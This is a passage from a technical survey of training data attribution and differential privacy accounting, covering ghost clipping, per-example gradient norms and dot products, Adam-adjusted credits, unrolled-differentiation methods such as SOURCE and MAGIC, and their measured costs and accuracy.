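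TracInCP can also score an example that was never in the training set, because it uses only the example's gradient at the saved checkpoints. Garima and colleagues interpret such a score as an estimate of the influence the example would have had if training had visited it at those points. A high TracInCP score is therefore not evidence that the model trained on the example.

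## Computing per-example records at close to normal training cost, 2015 to 2026

Computing an individual privacy total requires the length of each example's gradient, and computing a credit requires the dot product of that gradient with a query's gradient. Ordinary training software supplies neither, because it adds up the gradients in a batch as it computes them and keeps only the sum. Storing them separately takes much more memory. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so one example's gradient for that layer takes 67 MB at 4 bytes per number. A batch of 1,024 examples would take 69 GB for that layer, compared with 67 MB for the sum.

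The program could save memory by processing the examples one at a time. Goodfellow (2015) estimates in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* that this roughly doubles the number of operations, but the slowdown is much worse because graphics processors (GPUs) are efficient only when they process many examples in parallel.

### Ghost clipping

Goodfellow found a way to calculate the length of each example's gradient without building the gradient itself. The method was intended for importance sampling rather than privacy. In importance sampling, training draws examples with long gradients more often.

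Consider a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. For one example, let a be the list of inputs and b the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The weight from input j to output k multiplies aⱼ and affects the loss only through output k, so its gradient is aⱼbₖ. The gradient of the whole matrix is the table of all these products, known as the outer product of a and b. Its squared length is

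Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼ²bₖ² = (Σⱼ aⱼ²)(Σₖ bₖ²) = ‖a‖²‖b‖².

For example, if a is (1, 2) and b is (3, 0, 4), the six products are 3, 0, 4, 6, 0 and 8. Their squares add up to 125, which is the squared length of a, 5, times the squared length of b, 25. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the program squares 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It already has both lists, since the forward pass computes a and the backward pass computes b. Adding the squared lengths for all the layers gives the squared length of the full gradient.

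This works only if an example's loss doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch. Batch normalisation, common in image models, breaks this condition because it rescales each example using averages over the batch, but the layer normalisation used in language models does not.

Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, extended the method to text and named it ghost clipping, because the per-example gradient never appears. They combined it with an earlier way of clipping by Lee and Kifer:

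1. Run the backward pass and calculate the length of every example's gradient.
2. Multiply each example's loss by C divided by that length, or by 1 if the length is below the clipping norm C.
3. Run a second backward pass on the rescaled losses, which produces the sum of the clipped gradients.

*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (El Mais, Chehab and colleagues, 2026) measured the memory savings on a variant of GPT-2. Fine-tuning it with DP-SGD took 19.0 GB of GPU memory with separate gradients and 6.8 GB with ghost clipping, compared with 5.5 GB for ordinary training. Both clipping methods gave the same accuracy.

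The second backward pass takes time. *FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the In-Run Data Shapley group) avoids the repeated work by merging the calculation of lengths, the clipping and the summing into a single GPU operation. Pretraining Llama-13B with it on four GPUs ran at 90% of the speed of non-private training. *FlashDP* clips each layer's gradient separately, so it differs slightly from the DP-SGD described earlier. Attribution that leaves the gradients unclipped doesn't need the second pass.

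### Long sequences

A language model applies the same weights to every token in a text. The gradient for a text of T tokens is therefore a sum of T outer products, one for each token, and its squared length is

Σₜ Σᵤ (aₜ · aᵤ)(bₜ · bᵤ), with t and u each running over all T tokens.

The program fills two T × T tables with inner products, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) applies the same idea to image models, using image positions instead of tokens.

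The two tables contain 2T² numbers, while the gradient of a layer with d₁ inputs and d₂ outputs contains d₁d₂. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend building the gradient when 2T² is at least d₁d₂. This gives the following limits:

| Size of the layer | Numbers in one gradient | Length above which building it takes less memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 × 768 | 0.6 million | 543 tokens |
| 768 × 3,072 | 2.4 million | 1,086 tokens |
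| 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million | 2,896 tokens |

The first two layers have the same sizes as layers in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues trained on texts of up to 1,024 tokens. At that length, ghost computation saves memory only in the larger of the two.

The limit for computing time is lower. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) gives operation counts of about Td₁d₂ for building the gradient and about T²(d₁ + d₂) for the ghost method. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, these are equal at 2,048 tokens. The actual limit also depends on how fast the GPU can move data, as *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) notes.

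At 100,000 tokens, a length Ullah and colleagues associate with current language models, the two tables would take up 80 GB for each example. The gradient would take up 67 MB, and the program could build it for one layer at a time, measure it, and delete it. Ullah and colleagues propose a third option, which multiplies the b vectors by a random matrix with about 32 columns before combining them with the a vectors. Memory then grows in proportion to T instead of T². In tests on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, this cut memory by up to 40% and halved the computation for the largest linear layer.

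With 32 columns, the random method's estimate of a layer's squared length can have a standard deviation of up to a quarter of the true value. Ullah and colleagues had to prove a new privacy bound to account for this error, and found that they needed only slightly more noise. A ledger that used these estimates would contain the same errors, although they would partly average out over many steps.

### The ghost dot product

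Wang and colleagues use the same algebra for two different examples. If their gradients in a layer are the outer products of a and b and of a′ and b′, the dot product is

Σⱼ Σₖ aⱼbₖa′ⱼb′ₖ = (a · a′)(b · b′).

The dot product of two texts' gradients is Σₜ Σᵤ (aₜ · a′ᵤ)(bₜ · b′ᵤ), which equals the squared length when the two texts are the same. The calculation is simpler in an input embedding layer, which stores one row of weights per vocabulary token. *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness* (2025) explains that two positions contribute b · b′ if they contain the same token and zero otherwise.

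To get the query's a′ and b′, the program adds the query to the training batch and runs one backward pass on the sum of all the losses, which provides the inputs and output gradients of the query and of every training example. The program then calculates the parameter update from the saved a and b of the training examples alone, so that the model does not train on the query used to test it. This step also comes from private training, where researchers developed it to avoid ghost clipping's second backward pass.

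Second-order credits also need the product g_zᵀHG, where H is the Hessian of the query's loss and G is the sum of the batch's gradients. H is far too large to build, but a second backward pass can compute HG as the derivative of g_q · G with respect to the parameters, with G held fixed. HG is the same for every example in the batch, so one extra pass is enough for all of them.

On one A100 GPU, training GPT-2 small with first-order credits took nearly the same time as normal training, and training with second-order credits took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than a program that computed the gradients separately.

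### More queries and larger batches

Wang and colleagues describe the calculation for a single query. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) points out that the computation needed for ghost dot products grows in proportion to the number of queries and the square of the sequence length. With 100 separate queries, a batch of 16 texts would become a batch of 116, and every layer would need 1,600 dot products at each step.

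If each training text needs only one credit for the whole query set, the program can first add up the queries' gradients into one sum, V, for each layer. It then calculates Σₜ aₜᵀVbₜ for each training text, which needs no T × T tables. *DAiSy* (2026) uses this formula to choose data during pretraining. Scoring takes 5.0% of the training computation, and updating V every 200 steps takes about another 0.6%. Between updates, V comes from an older version of the model. The developer also can't drop or reweight individual queries after training, because V combines them.

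When a batch doesn't fit into GPU memory, developers use gradient accumulation, splitting the batch into smaller parts and adding up their gradients before updating the parameters. The program can still compute first-order credits, because each example's dot product depends only on that example and the query, but it has to include the query in every part or save the query's a′ and b′. Second-order credits are harder because G isn't complete until the last part is finished, so the program would then have to go back through the earlier parts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient accumulation may increase the running time but don't measure by how much.

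### Shared weights

Adding up squared lengths by layer assumes that no two layers share weights. Many language models, including the original GPT-2, use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens at the end. The gradient of this matrix is a sum of two parts, g_in and g_out, so its squared length is

‖g_in‖² + ‖g_out‖² + 2 g_in · g_out.

Standard ghost clipping leaves out the last term. El Mais and colleagues write that they know of no way to compute it without building the gradients. When they built the gradients, training DistilGPT2 took 877 minutes instead of 110. They recommend giving the two layers separate weights, which also made private training more accurate.

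Ding, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer*, had already published a formula for the missing term. It uses an array with a row for every token in the vocabulary for each example, which for GPT-2 would be about 39 million numbers. But this isn't necessary either, because both parts are sums of outer products and the formula for two texts applies to them:

g_in · g_out = Σₜ Σᵤ pᵤ(xₜ)(bₜ · hᵤ).

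Here xₜ is the token at position t, bₜ is the gradient with respect to its embedding, hᵤ is the model's final internal vector at position u, and pᵤ(xₜ) is the gradient with respect to the model's score for token xₜ at position u. The calculation needs only two more T × T tables. The eightfold slowdown therefore comes from that particular implementation and can be avoided even with shared weights.

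Credits have the same problem. A program that treats the two uses of the matrix as separate layers omits two products from every credit: the example's g_in with the query's g_out, and the example's g_out with the query's g_in.

### Adam

All the calculations so far assume that the update is a sum of gradients. Adam instead keeps two running averages for every parameter. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, its update is

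mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)g

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)g²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηₜmₜ / (√vₜ + c),

where g is the batch's gradient and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The averages depend on earlier batches, and g² makes each example's effect depend on the rest of the current batch. The first step of training is an extreme case. With the correction included, Adam moves every parameter by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. If two examples have the same gradient, either one alone would produce the same step as both together, so the update is no longer a sum of their separate effects.

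Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, deal with the first problem by holding the state fixed. They treat mₜ₋₁ and vₜ₋₁ as given, like the parameters at the start of the step. For the second problem, they replace 1/(√vₜ + c) with a linear approximation around vₜ₋₁, multiply out the update and drop every term that contains a square or higher power of the gradient. The part that depends on example z is then

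ηₜ(1 − β₁) Σⱼ (g_q)ⱼ(g_z)ⱼ / Aⱼ, with Aⱼ = √(vₜ₋₁)ⱼ + c.

This is the SGD credit with each parameter's contribution divided by the recent size of that parameter's gradients. Dropping the higher powers also removes the linear correction to the denominator, so the method in effect keeps the denominator at its previous value. The scaled query gradient is no longer an outer product, but the program can build it once per layer and use the same formula as *DAiSy*. *OPUS* (2026) also combines ghost computation with Adam-type scaling and compresses the gradients with random projections.

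With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the factor (1 − β₁) means that only a tenth of an example's gradient enters the current step. The rest enters later steps through the running average, but the example gets no credit for it there. Ding, Zhang and colleagues also add the effect of the old average mₜ₋₁ to each example's credit. This doesn't change the ranking within a batch, but summing the credits over a batch of 16 would count that effect 16 times. Unlike exact SGD credits, these credits therefore don't add up to the model's improvement.

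*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) describes an alternative that follows each example's effect on the averages through all later steps. It needs a saved copy of the averages for each step and every per-example gradient, which ghost computation is meant to avoid forming.

#### Speed and accuracy

Ding, Zhang and colleagues timed their method on GPT-2 small with batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens:

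| Program | Texts per second | Peak memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal training with AdamW, a version of Adam | 92.41 | 5,179.0 MB |
| With linearised credits | 87.85 | 5,179.6 MB |
| With separate gradients | 25.58 | 12,965.0 MB |

The linearised version kept about 95% of normal throughput. It was 3.4 times faster than the version with separate gradients, whereas Wang and colleagues reported a factor of more than 30 for the same model and type of GPU. The separate-gradient programs evidently differed, so the factor of 30 is partly due to an inefficient baseline. The two papers agree on speed relative to normal training, which is the more useful comparison.

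The paper gives several correlations, which measure different things:

| Correlation | What it compares |
| --- | --- |
| 0.058 | Shapley values from repeated retraining with SGD and with Adam |
| 0.11 | Credits from one run with SGD and a separate run with Adam |
| 0.74 | SGD credits and the actual changes in loss after single Adam steps |
| Above 0.99 | Adam credits before linearisation and the same actual changes |
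| 0.98 | Adam credits before and after linearisation |

The abstract presents 0.11 as evidence that SGD credits fail to match true contributions under Adam, but that figure seems to come from comparing separate runs, which can disagree because of noise as well as the optimiser. Noise also affects the 0.058, since Shapley values from retraining are noisy even with one optimiser. The best evidence about using SGD credits for an Adam run is the 0.74, although the paper's experiments section gives 0.84 for what appears to be the same comparison. SGD credits are therefore a mediocre substitute but still have some use.

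The figure above 0.99 is for the full formula, not the fast version. As the example of Adam's first step suggests, the fast version matched the full formula less well in the first 10 steps, with a correlation of 0.75. Each of these comparisons with actual changes in loss covers only a single step.

#### Conflicting ranks for SGD credits

Ding, Zhang and colleagues repeated the paraphrase experiment of Wang and colleagues, with very different results for the SGD formula. The table gives the average rank of the original text:

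| Query | SGD, original study (about 320,000 texts) | SGD, 2026 study (about 1,000 texts) | Adam, 2026 study (about 1,000 texts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains the original text | 1 | 166.4 | 3.4 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 150.0 | 6.6 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 32.3 | 192.6 | 96.6 |
| Related topic | 145.6 | 233.0 | 69.4 |

In the newer study, credits computed with the SGD formula didn't rank a partly copied text in the top 15%. The use of Adam alone can't explain this, because Wang and colleagues also trained with AdamW and used the SGD formula as an approximation.

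The set-ups also differed. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on the Pile and used passages as queries. Ding, Zhang and colleagues trained the smaller DistilGPT-2 on about 350,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and used single sentences, which leave less text for the gradient to match. For the last two types of query, they also removed any sentence that shared names or long distinctive words with the source.

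That filter can't explain the poor result for partial copies. Influence functions may instead have ranked training texts mostly by the length of their gradients, since they placed the source at about 141 to 153 for all four types of query. Dividing by Aⱼ reduces the weight of parameters with large gradients, which could be why the Adam formula did better. But the Adam formula ranked the source higher for a related topic than for a heavier paraphrase, so these averages are still noisy.

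Ding, Zhang and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring 10% to 30% of a set of film reviews and retrained. With Adam, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points higher than after removing reviews at random. With SGD training and SGD credits, accuracy was lower overall, but the gain over random removal was larger, at 2.6 to 5.2 points. They didn't use SGD credits to choose data for Adam, which would have been the direct test. *OptiSelect* (2026) reports that the 2024 paper on LESS, a method that added Adam's scaling to TracIn, made that comparison and found that the Adam version consistently chose better data.

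### Saving compressed gradients for later queries

Credits require choosing a query before training starts. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) avoids this by saving a compressed version of each example's gradient during training. For each layer, it multiplies the a and b vectors by small random matrices before forming their outer products. The dot product of two compressed gradients is then an unbiased estimate of the dot product of the full gradients. In the same backward pass, it collects statistics for approximating the inverse Hessian in influence functions.

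Nautiyal tested this with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The comparison was with LogIX, an attribution tool that developers normally run after training but that can also run during it:

| Model | Traceprop, added time | LogIX, added time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.3% | 27.0% |

LogIX's default settings need a second pass over the data and added 148% overhead on the smaller model. Nautiyal couldn't explain why Traceprop's overhead grew with model size. The larger model also used a different number format, so the two measurements are not enough to predict the overhead for even larger models.

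Nautiyal retrained a small transformer on random subsets of the data and checked whether the scores predicted the results. Both tools predicted them equally well, with correlations of about 0.64. On the pretrained Pythia-160M, no method's correlation exceeded about 0.07, probably because the model barely depended on any single fine-tuning example. In a search for mislabelled examples, scoring each example against itself necessarily gave the same ranking as gradient length. The version with curvature did slightly worse.

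A score computed for a query after training also differs from a credit. The saved gradients come from many points in training, but unless the developer kept checkpoints, the query's gradient can be computed only at the final parameters. The score then multiplies gradients from different versions of the model, so it doesn't measure how the query's loss changed during training.

### Storage

A ledger of running totals is small by the standards of large training runs. At 4 bytes per credit, a ledger for a billion sequences and 100 queries takes 400 GB. If each sequence appears only once, this ledger already contains every per-step entry. With several passes, storing every entry takes 400 GB per pass. The Pythia run described earlier would produce about 59 GB for 100 queries.

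Full gradients are too large to store. For GPT-2 small, each is about 500 MB, so a billion of them would need 500 million GB. Traceprop's simplest version, which records only the last block of layers, needs 2 KB per example, or 2,000 GB for a billion examples. Storing credits for about 500 queries would take the same space, but the developer would have to choose those queries in advance.

Developers can also record nothing during training and run attribution on the finished model. *dattri-LLM* (2026) supports this for models with up to 110 billion parameters, although its speed tests covered only 512 training sequences per run. The compute required depends on how much of the training data developers examine, and can easily exceed what recording during training requires.

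The table compares the costs, but the set-ups vary too much for an exact ranking. In particular, Traceprop and LogIX recorded gradients only for small added matrices, on sequences of 128 tokens.

| Method | Effect on training time | Memory or storage | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD credits with separate gradients | Over 30 times slower than with ghost computation | One full gradient per example if kept | GPT-2 small |
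| Adam credits with separate gradients | 3.6 times slower | 13.0 GB instead of 5.2 GB | GPT-2 small |
| Ghost clipping | One extra backward pass | 6.8 GB instead of 5.5 GB | GPT-2 variant |
| *FlashDP* | 90% of normal throughput | Close to normal | Llama-13B |
| First-order SGD credits | Close to normal | 4 bytes per example and query | GPT-2 small |
| Second-order SGD credits | About 2 times slower | 4 bytes per example and query | GPT-2 small |
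| Linearised Adam credits | 95% of normal throughput | 0.6 MB extra, plus the credits | GPT-2 small |
| One credit for a whole query set | 5.6% more computation | 4 bytes per example | Pretraining with *DAiSy* |
| LogIX during training | 10.7% to 27.0% longer | Compressed gradients | Pythia-1B and 6.9B |
| Traceprop | 2.6% to 11.3% longer | Compressed gradients, from 2 KB per example | Pythia-1B and 6.9B |
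| Attribution after training | None, but at least one more pass over the data examined | Final model or checkpoints | Models up to 110B |

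## What later training does to an earlier contribution, 2019 to 2026

Counterfactual influence includes an example's effect on later steps, which In-Run credits leave out. Removing an example changes all the later gradients, which can cancel or multiply the example's effect.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose that a model has a single parameter and that using example z moves it by a small distance d. The loss on the later batches has curvature h, which means that their gradient rises by h for each unit that the parameter increases. At the next step, the gradients with and without z differ by hd. The step subtracts η times this difference, so the distance between the two runs becomes

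(1 − ηh)d.

Every later step multiplies the distance by the same factor. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the results are:

| Curvature | Factor per step | Distance after 5 steps | Distance after 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.03d | 0.001d |
| 0 | 1 | d | d |
| −5 | 1.5 | 7.6d | 58d |

With positive curvature, later examples pull the parameter towards the same minimum whether or not the run used z, so the effect of z shrinks. With negative curvature, the parameter is near the top of a hill in the loss, and a small change caused by z grows as training continues.

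The first-order credit is the same in all three cases, and it is 0.1 if z and the query both have a gradient of 1 when the run uses z. If the query's gradient is still 1 ten steps later, removing z would raise the final loss by about 0.0001, 0.1 or 5.8, depending on the curvature. The credits still add up to the model's improvement, because the credits of later examples include the rest of z's effect. Without z, those later credits would have been larger in the first case and smaller in the last.

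Privacy accounting avoids this problem because DP-SGD adds noise, which allows the composition theorem to compare the two runs at each step as if they started from the same parameters. The bound holds even with a curvature of −5, because the later steps enlarge both the noise and the distance between the runs 58-fold, so z becomes no easier to detect. Without noise, the two runs have different parameters after the first step that uses z, and the only option is to track the distance between them.

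### Following a change through the run

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, compare the actual run with a counterfactual one that has the same starting parameters and the same batches, except that z is missing. They call the difference in parameters the SGD-influence of z. In a network with many parameters, the Hessian Hₜ of the batch's loss takes the place of the curvature. If step s used z and step n was the last, the final difference is approximately

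Δ(z) = Mₙ ⋯ Mₛ₊₂ Mₛ₊₁ ηₛ∇ℓ(wₛ, z), with Mₜ = I − ηₜHₜ.

The factor on the right is the change that z made at its own step, and each matrix M applies the effect of one later step. If several steps used z, we add one such product for each. The dot product of Δ(z) with the query's gradient at the final parameters estimates how much higher the query's loss would have been without z. If every Hessian were zero, this estimate would differ from the first-order credit only in using the query's gradient at the final parameters instead of at step s.

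Hara and colleagues calculate this for all the training examples at once by working backwards. They start with u, the query's gradient at the end of training. At each step, they multiply the learning rate by the dot product of u with each example's gradient, add the result to that example's score, and replace u with u − ηₜHₜu. The backward pass takes a small multiple of the computation used for training. But the program has to save the parameters at every step, which would take about 10,000 GB for a GPT-2 small run of 20,000 steps.

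To test the scores, they trained models on 200 examples and retrained without each example in turn. The table gives the average agreement between the predicted and actual rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones:

| Data | Logistic regression: SGD-influence | Logistic regression: influence functions | Small network: SGD-influence | Small network: influence functions |
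| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census records | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The network had only two hidden layers of eight units, so its lower scores are not encouraging for larger models. Some of the error arises because the formula uses Hessians from the actual run, although the counterfactual run passes through different parameters. Hara and colleagues proved an error bound for non-convex losses that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

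The scores were still useful for cleaning data. Removing the images scored as harmful reduced errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and tracing back through only the last of the 20 training passes worked about as well as tracing through all 20.

### Dividing the run into segments

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) saves storage by dividing training into a few segments. Its method, SOURCE, treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each segment and estimates them from a handful of checkpoints. In a direction with curvature h, a segment of K steps at learning rate η multiplies any earlier change by about e^(−ηKh). Later training therefore shrinks changes in directions of high curvature and keeps changes in flat directions.

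For examples used within a segment, SOURCE replaces the 1/h of influence functions with (1 − e^(−ηKh))/h. The two are nearly equal when the curvature h is high. In a flat direction, where h is near zero, 1/h can be very large, but SOURCE's factor never exceeds ηK because K steps at learning rate η can move the parameters only a limited distance.

SOURCE also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature for the usual loss functions. This keeps the calculation stable but prevents SOURCE from representing the growth in the last row of the one-parameter table.

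Bae and colleagues evaluated SOURCE with the linear datamodelling score (LDS), now a standard test. Researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the data, predict the effect on a query by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset, and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual results. With scores from a single trained model, SOURCE did better than TracIn and influence functions on every task, including one with a 120-million-parameter GPT-2 model. All the methods did much worse when only one example was left out.

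SOURCE's advantage was clearest where influence functions lack a justification. When training stopped after three passes over the data, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn. SOURCE also did well at estimating how one dataset affected the final model when the model had then trained on another. Influence functions cannot separate the two stages.

SOURCE used six checkpoints in these tests, so it took six times as much compute as influence functions with the same approximation to the Hessian. A version that averages the parameters within each of three segments takes three times as much compute as influence functions.

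### Storing the effect for later queries

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, which shares some authors with In-Run Data Shapley, proposes a method that keeps the exact order of the batches. The method stores a compressed version of Δ(z), called a data value embedding, for each training example. After training, a developer can multiply this embedding by the gradient of any query at the final parameters, so they don't need to choose the query set in advance.

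The method approximates each Hessian by a sum of products of per-example gradients. If g_z is the gradient of z at step s and g_x the gradient of a later example x at its own step, the formula becomes

Δ(z) = ηₛg_z − ηₛ Σ (g_x · g_z) Δ(x), with the sum over all examples x in later steps.

A later example whose gradient resembles z's therefore reduces z's effect. If many texts about quantum computing follow an early one, the early text has little influence on the final model, because the model would have learned the same things from the others. In-Run credits tend to favour the earlier of two copies, but here the second copy lowers the score of the first.

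The program saves compressed gradients during training, then calculates the embeddings by working backwards from the last step. For Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, the embeddings took up 171 GB. The calculation after training processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions that has to recompute every gradient at the final parameters.

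The evidence for accuracy comes from a much smaller model, a network for handwritten digits. The scores had a high rank correlation with the results of retraining with one image left out at a time, while influence functions had a very weak one. The formula also approximates Adam with plain SGD.

### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example a weight of 1 and calculate the exact derivative of the query's final loss with respect to each weight. They differentiate back through every training step, including Adam's running averages, without approximating the Hessian or the optimiser. Like Hara and colleagues, they fix the starting parameters and the batch order, so the scores describe how one specific model would have differed rather than what retraining would produce on average.

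MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but it predicts the effect of removing an example by assuming that the loss changes linearly as the example's weight falls from 1 to 0. This works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in the examples' weights roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth, so developers may have to modify them before using MAGIC.

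Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with their predictions. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance. The scale was also much larger than before. As of 2024, Bae and colleagues knew of no exact calculation of this kind on a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

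#### Fewer backward passes

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each query. According to Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, each pass takes about as much compute as training. Answering 100 queries would therefore take roughly as much compute as 100 more training runs.

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of backward passes by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so one pass can return any weighted sum of the queries' scores. If a developer needs only one score per training example for the whole query set, a single pass is enough. To recover separate scores, the program computes several weighted sums and estimates each query's scores by combining them. Finding the right combination takes one extra forward calculation per backward pass. This works well if the queries depend on the training data in similar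 ways.

The best weighted sums depend on the purpose. MAGE is designed to recover the scores themselves, so queries with large scores matter most. SPELL gives all queries equal importance and is designed to achieve a high LDS. In tests on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, each beat the available alternatives on its own objective at a range of budgets.

#### Long runs

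Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested in *MathaMAGICal* whether MAGIC works for pretraining. They trained small language models from scratch on equal parts web text and synthetic arithmetic, and used held-out arithmetic problems as queries. In a run of 30,518 steps, the derivative that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run. The usual 32-bit format can't hold numbers much above 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the training blocks had no finite score.

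Limiting the size of the derivative removed the overflow but didn't make the scores accurate. Scores for short stretches of training were much better:

| Part of training scored | Parameters | LDS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole run, with the derivative limited | 86 million | 0.17 and 0.22 |
| 25 steps | 86 million | 0.99 |
| 400 steps, with smaller batches | 86 million | −0.08 |
| Four windows of 100 steps | 152 million | 0.86 to 0.99 |

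The two figures for the whole run come from different seeds with only 12 retrained models each, so they are imprecise. The result for 400 steps may be partly due to the smaller batches. Even so, the high correlations that Ilyas and Engstrom found evidently don't hold for every long run. Their tests covered an image classifier and a fine-tuning run, which usually take far fewer steps than pretraining.

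A good score for a 100-step window predicts an example's effect on the model at the end of that window, but not how much of that effect remains when training ends.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also scored examples by multiplying the training and query gradients at a single checkpoint, and these scores had almost no correlation with the results of retraining. This counts against using one checkpoint for TracIn-type scores, but it doesn't test credits calculated at every step.

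### Influence at different stages of training

When measured with data value embeddings, a batch's influence on the final Pythia-410M model depended strongly on when training used it. Influence was very high for batches in a short period at the start, dropped to a low level for those that followed, and then rose gradually for batches closer to the end. The earliest batches made large changes while the loss was falling quickly, and later training didn't fully erase them. Batches from the middle made smaller changes, and many similar examples came afterwards. The last batches had little training after them to reduce their effect.

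By contrast, the average In-Run credit per text shrinks as training goes on. A late text may lower the loss only slightly but still influence the final model more than a text from the middle of training. However, the rising curve is adjusted for the learning rate, which developers often lower towards the end, so the actual influence of late batches may rise less than the curve suggests.

Another experiment supports the pattern. Choosing batches whose gradients matched those of a validation set improved the model nearly as much when done only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 as when done throughout training.

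An example's influence can also change sign. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a two-layer network to list the features of animals and plants. The network learned to distinguish animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. At first, training on the dog improved its predictions for the sparrow, because both are animals. Once the network was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse.

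Retraining without the dog confirmed this. In another test, they removed an example only for short periods, and the loss changed most when they removed it while its estimated influence was highest. Lee, Smith and colleagues found that influence between tokens such as delimiters changed suddenly in language models, at times that matched known stages of learning.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found a similar result for kinds of data in their arithmetic experiments. Worked examples were most overrepresented among the most helpful blocks before the model could solve the held-out problems, and separate arithmetic facts were most overrepresented while it was learning to solve them. A ledger that keeps only a total for each example would not show these changes, so the entries for separate steps are worth keeping.

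### Comparing distributions over models

In the arithmetic experiments, a block's score in one run hardly predicted its score in another. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the rank correlation between scores for the same blocks was at most 0.09. Finding out what an example usually does therefore requires looking at many runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues apply the same propagation formula forwards. During training, the program keeps one extra vector r for an example z. At each step it multiplies r by I − ηₜHₜ and, if the batch contains z, adds the learning rate times z's gradient. The final r shows how the parameters would change without z, so it can be used to calculate z's effect on any query. Working backwards instead gives the scores of all examples for one query. The forward method doesn't need to save earlier parameters.

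Mlodozeniec and colleagues repeat this over many runs and shift each final model by its own r. This gives them two sets of models, one from actual training and one that approximates training without z. They then compare the distributions of some measurement, such as the loss on a query, in one of three ways:

- the change in the average;
- the change in the variance;
- the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other.

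In a simple regression problem, these measures picked out different examples. Removing one point changed the average prediction most, while removing its neighbour changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that seemed most harmful and retrained with the same seeds. Accuracy improved more when they chose the images by their average score over ten runs than when they chose them separately for each run. One reason may be that removing even one image can shift all the later batches, so fixing the seed does not fully control the comparison.

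Noise may also explain why Bae and colleagues got poor results for single examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared predictions with leave-one-out retraining and found almost no correlation in individual runs, but a clear correlation when they averaged over many seeds.

#### How far the likeness to differential privacy goes

Distributional attribution and differential privacy both compare the models that training may produce with and without an example z, but they measure the difference differently. Suppose that removing z raises the loss by exactly 0.001 in every run. The change in the average loss and the Wasserstein distance are both 0.001, but the privacy loss depends on how much the loss varies between runs. If it varies by 1, an observer who sees only the loss can hardly detect the removal. If every run on the same data gives exactly the same loss, the observer can detect the removal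 with certainty, and the privacy loss is infinite.

Distributional attribution uses the randomness already present in training, from starting parameters and batch order, while DP-SGD adds noise of a known size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore have to track the changes through every Hessian instead of adding up bounds on separate steps.

Their definition does not specify how to measure the difference, so a researcher could use the Rényi divergence from privacy accounting. But like the averages of Thudi and colleagues, an estimate from a limited number of runs would not be a guarantee.

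## Bounding what a group of examples can do, 2019 to 2026

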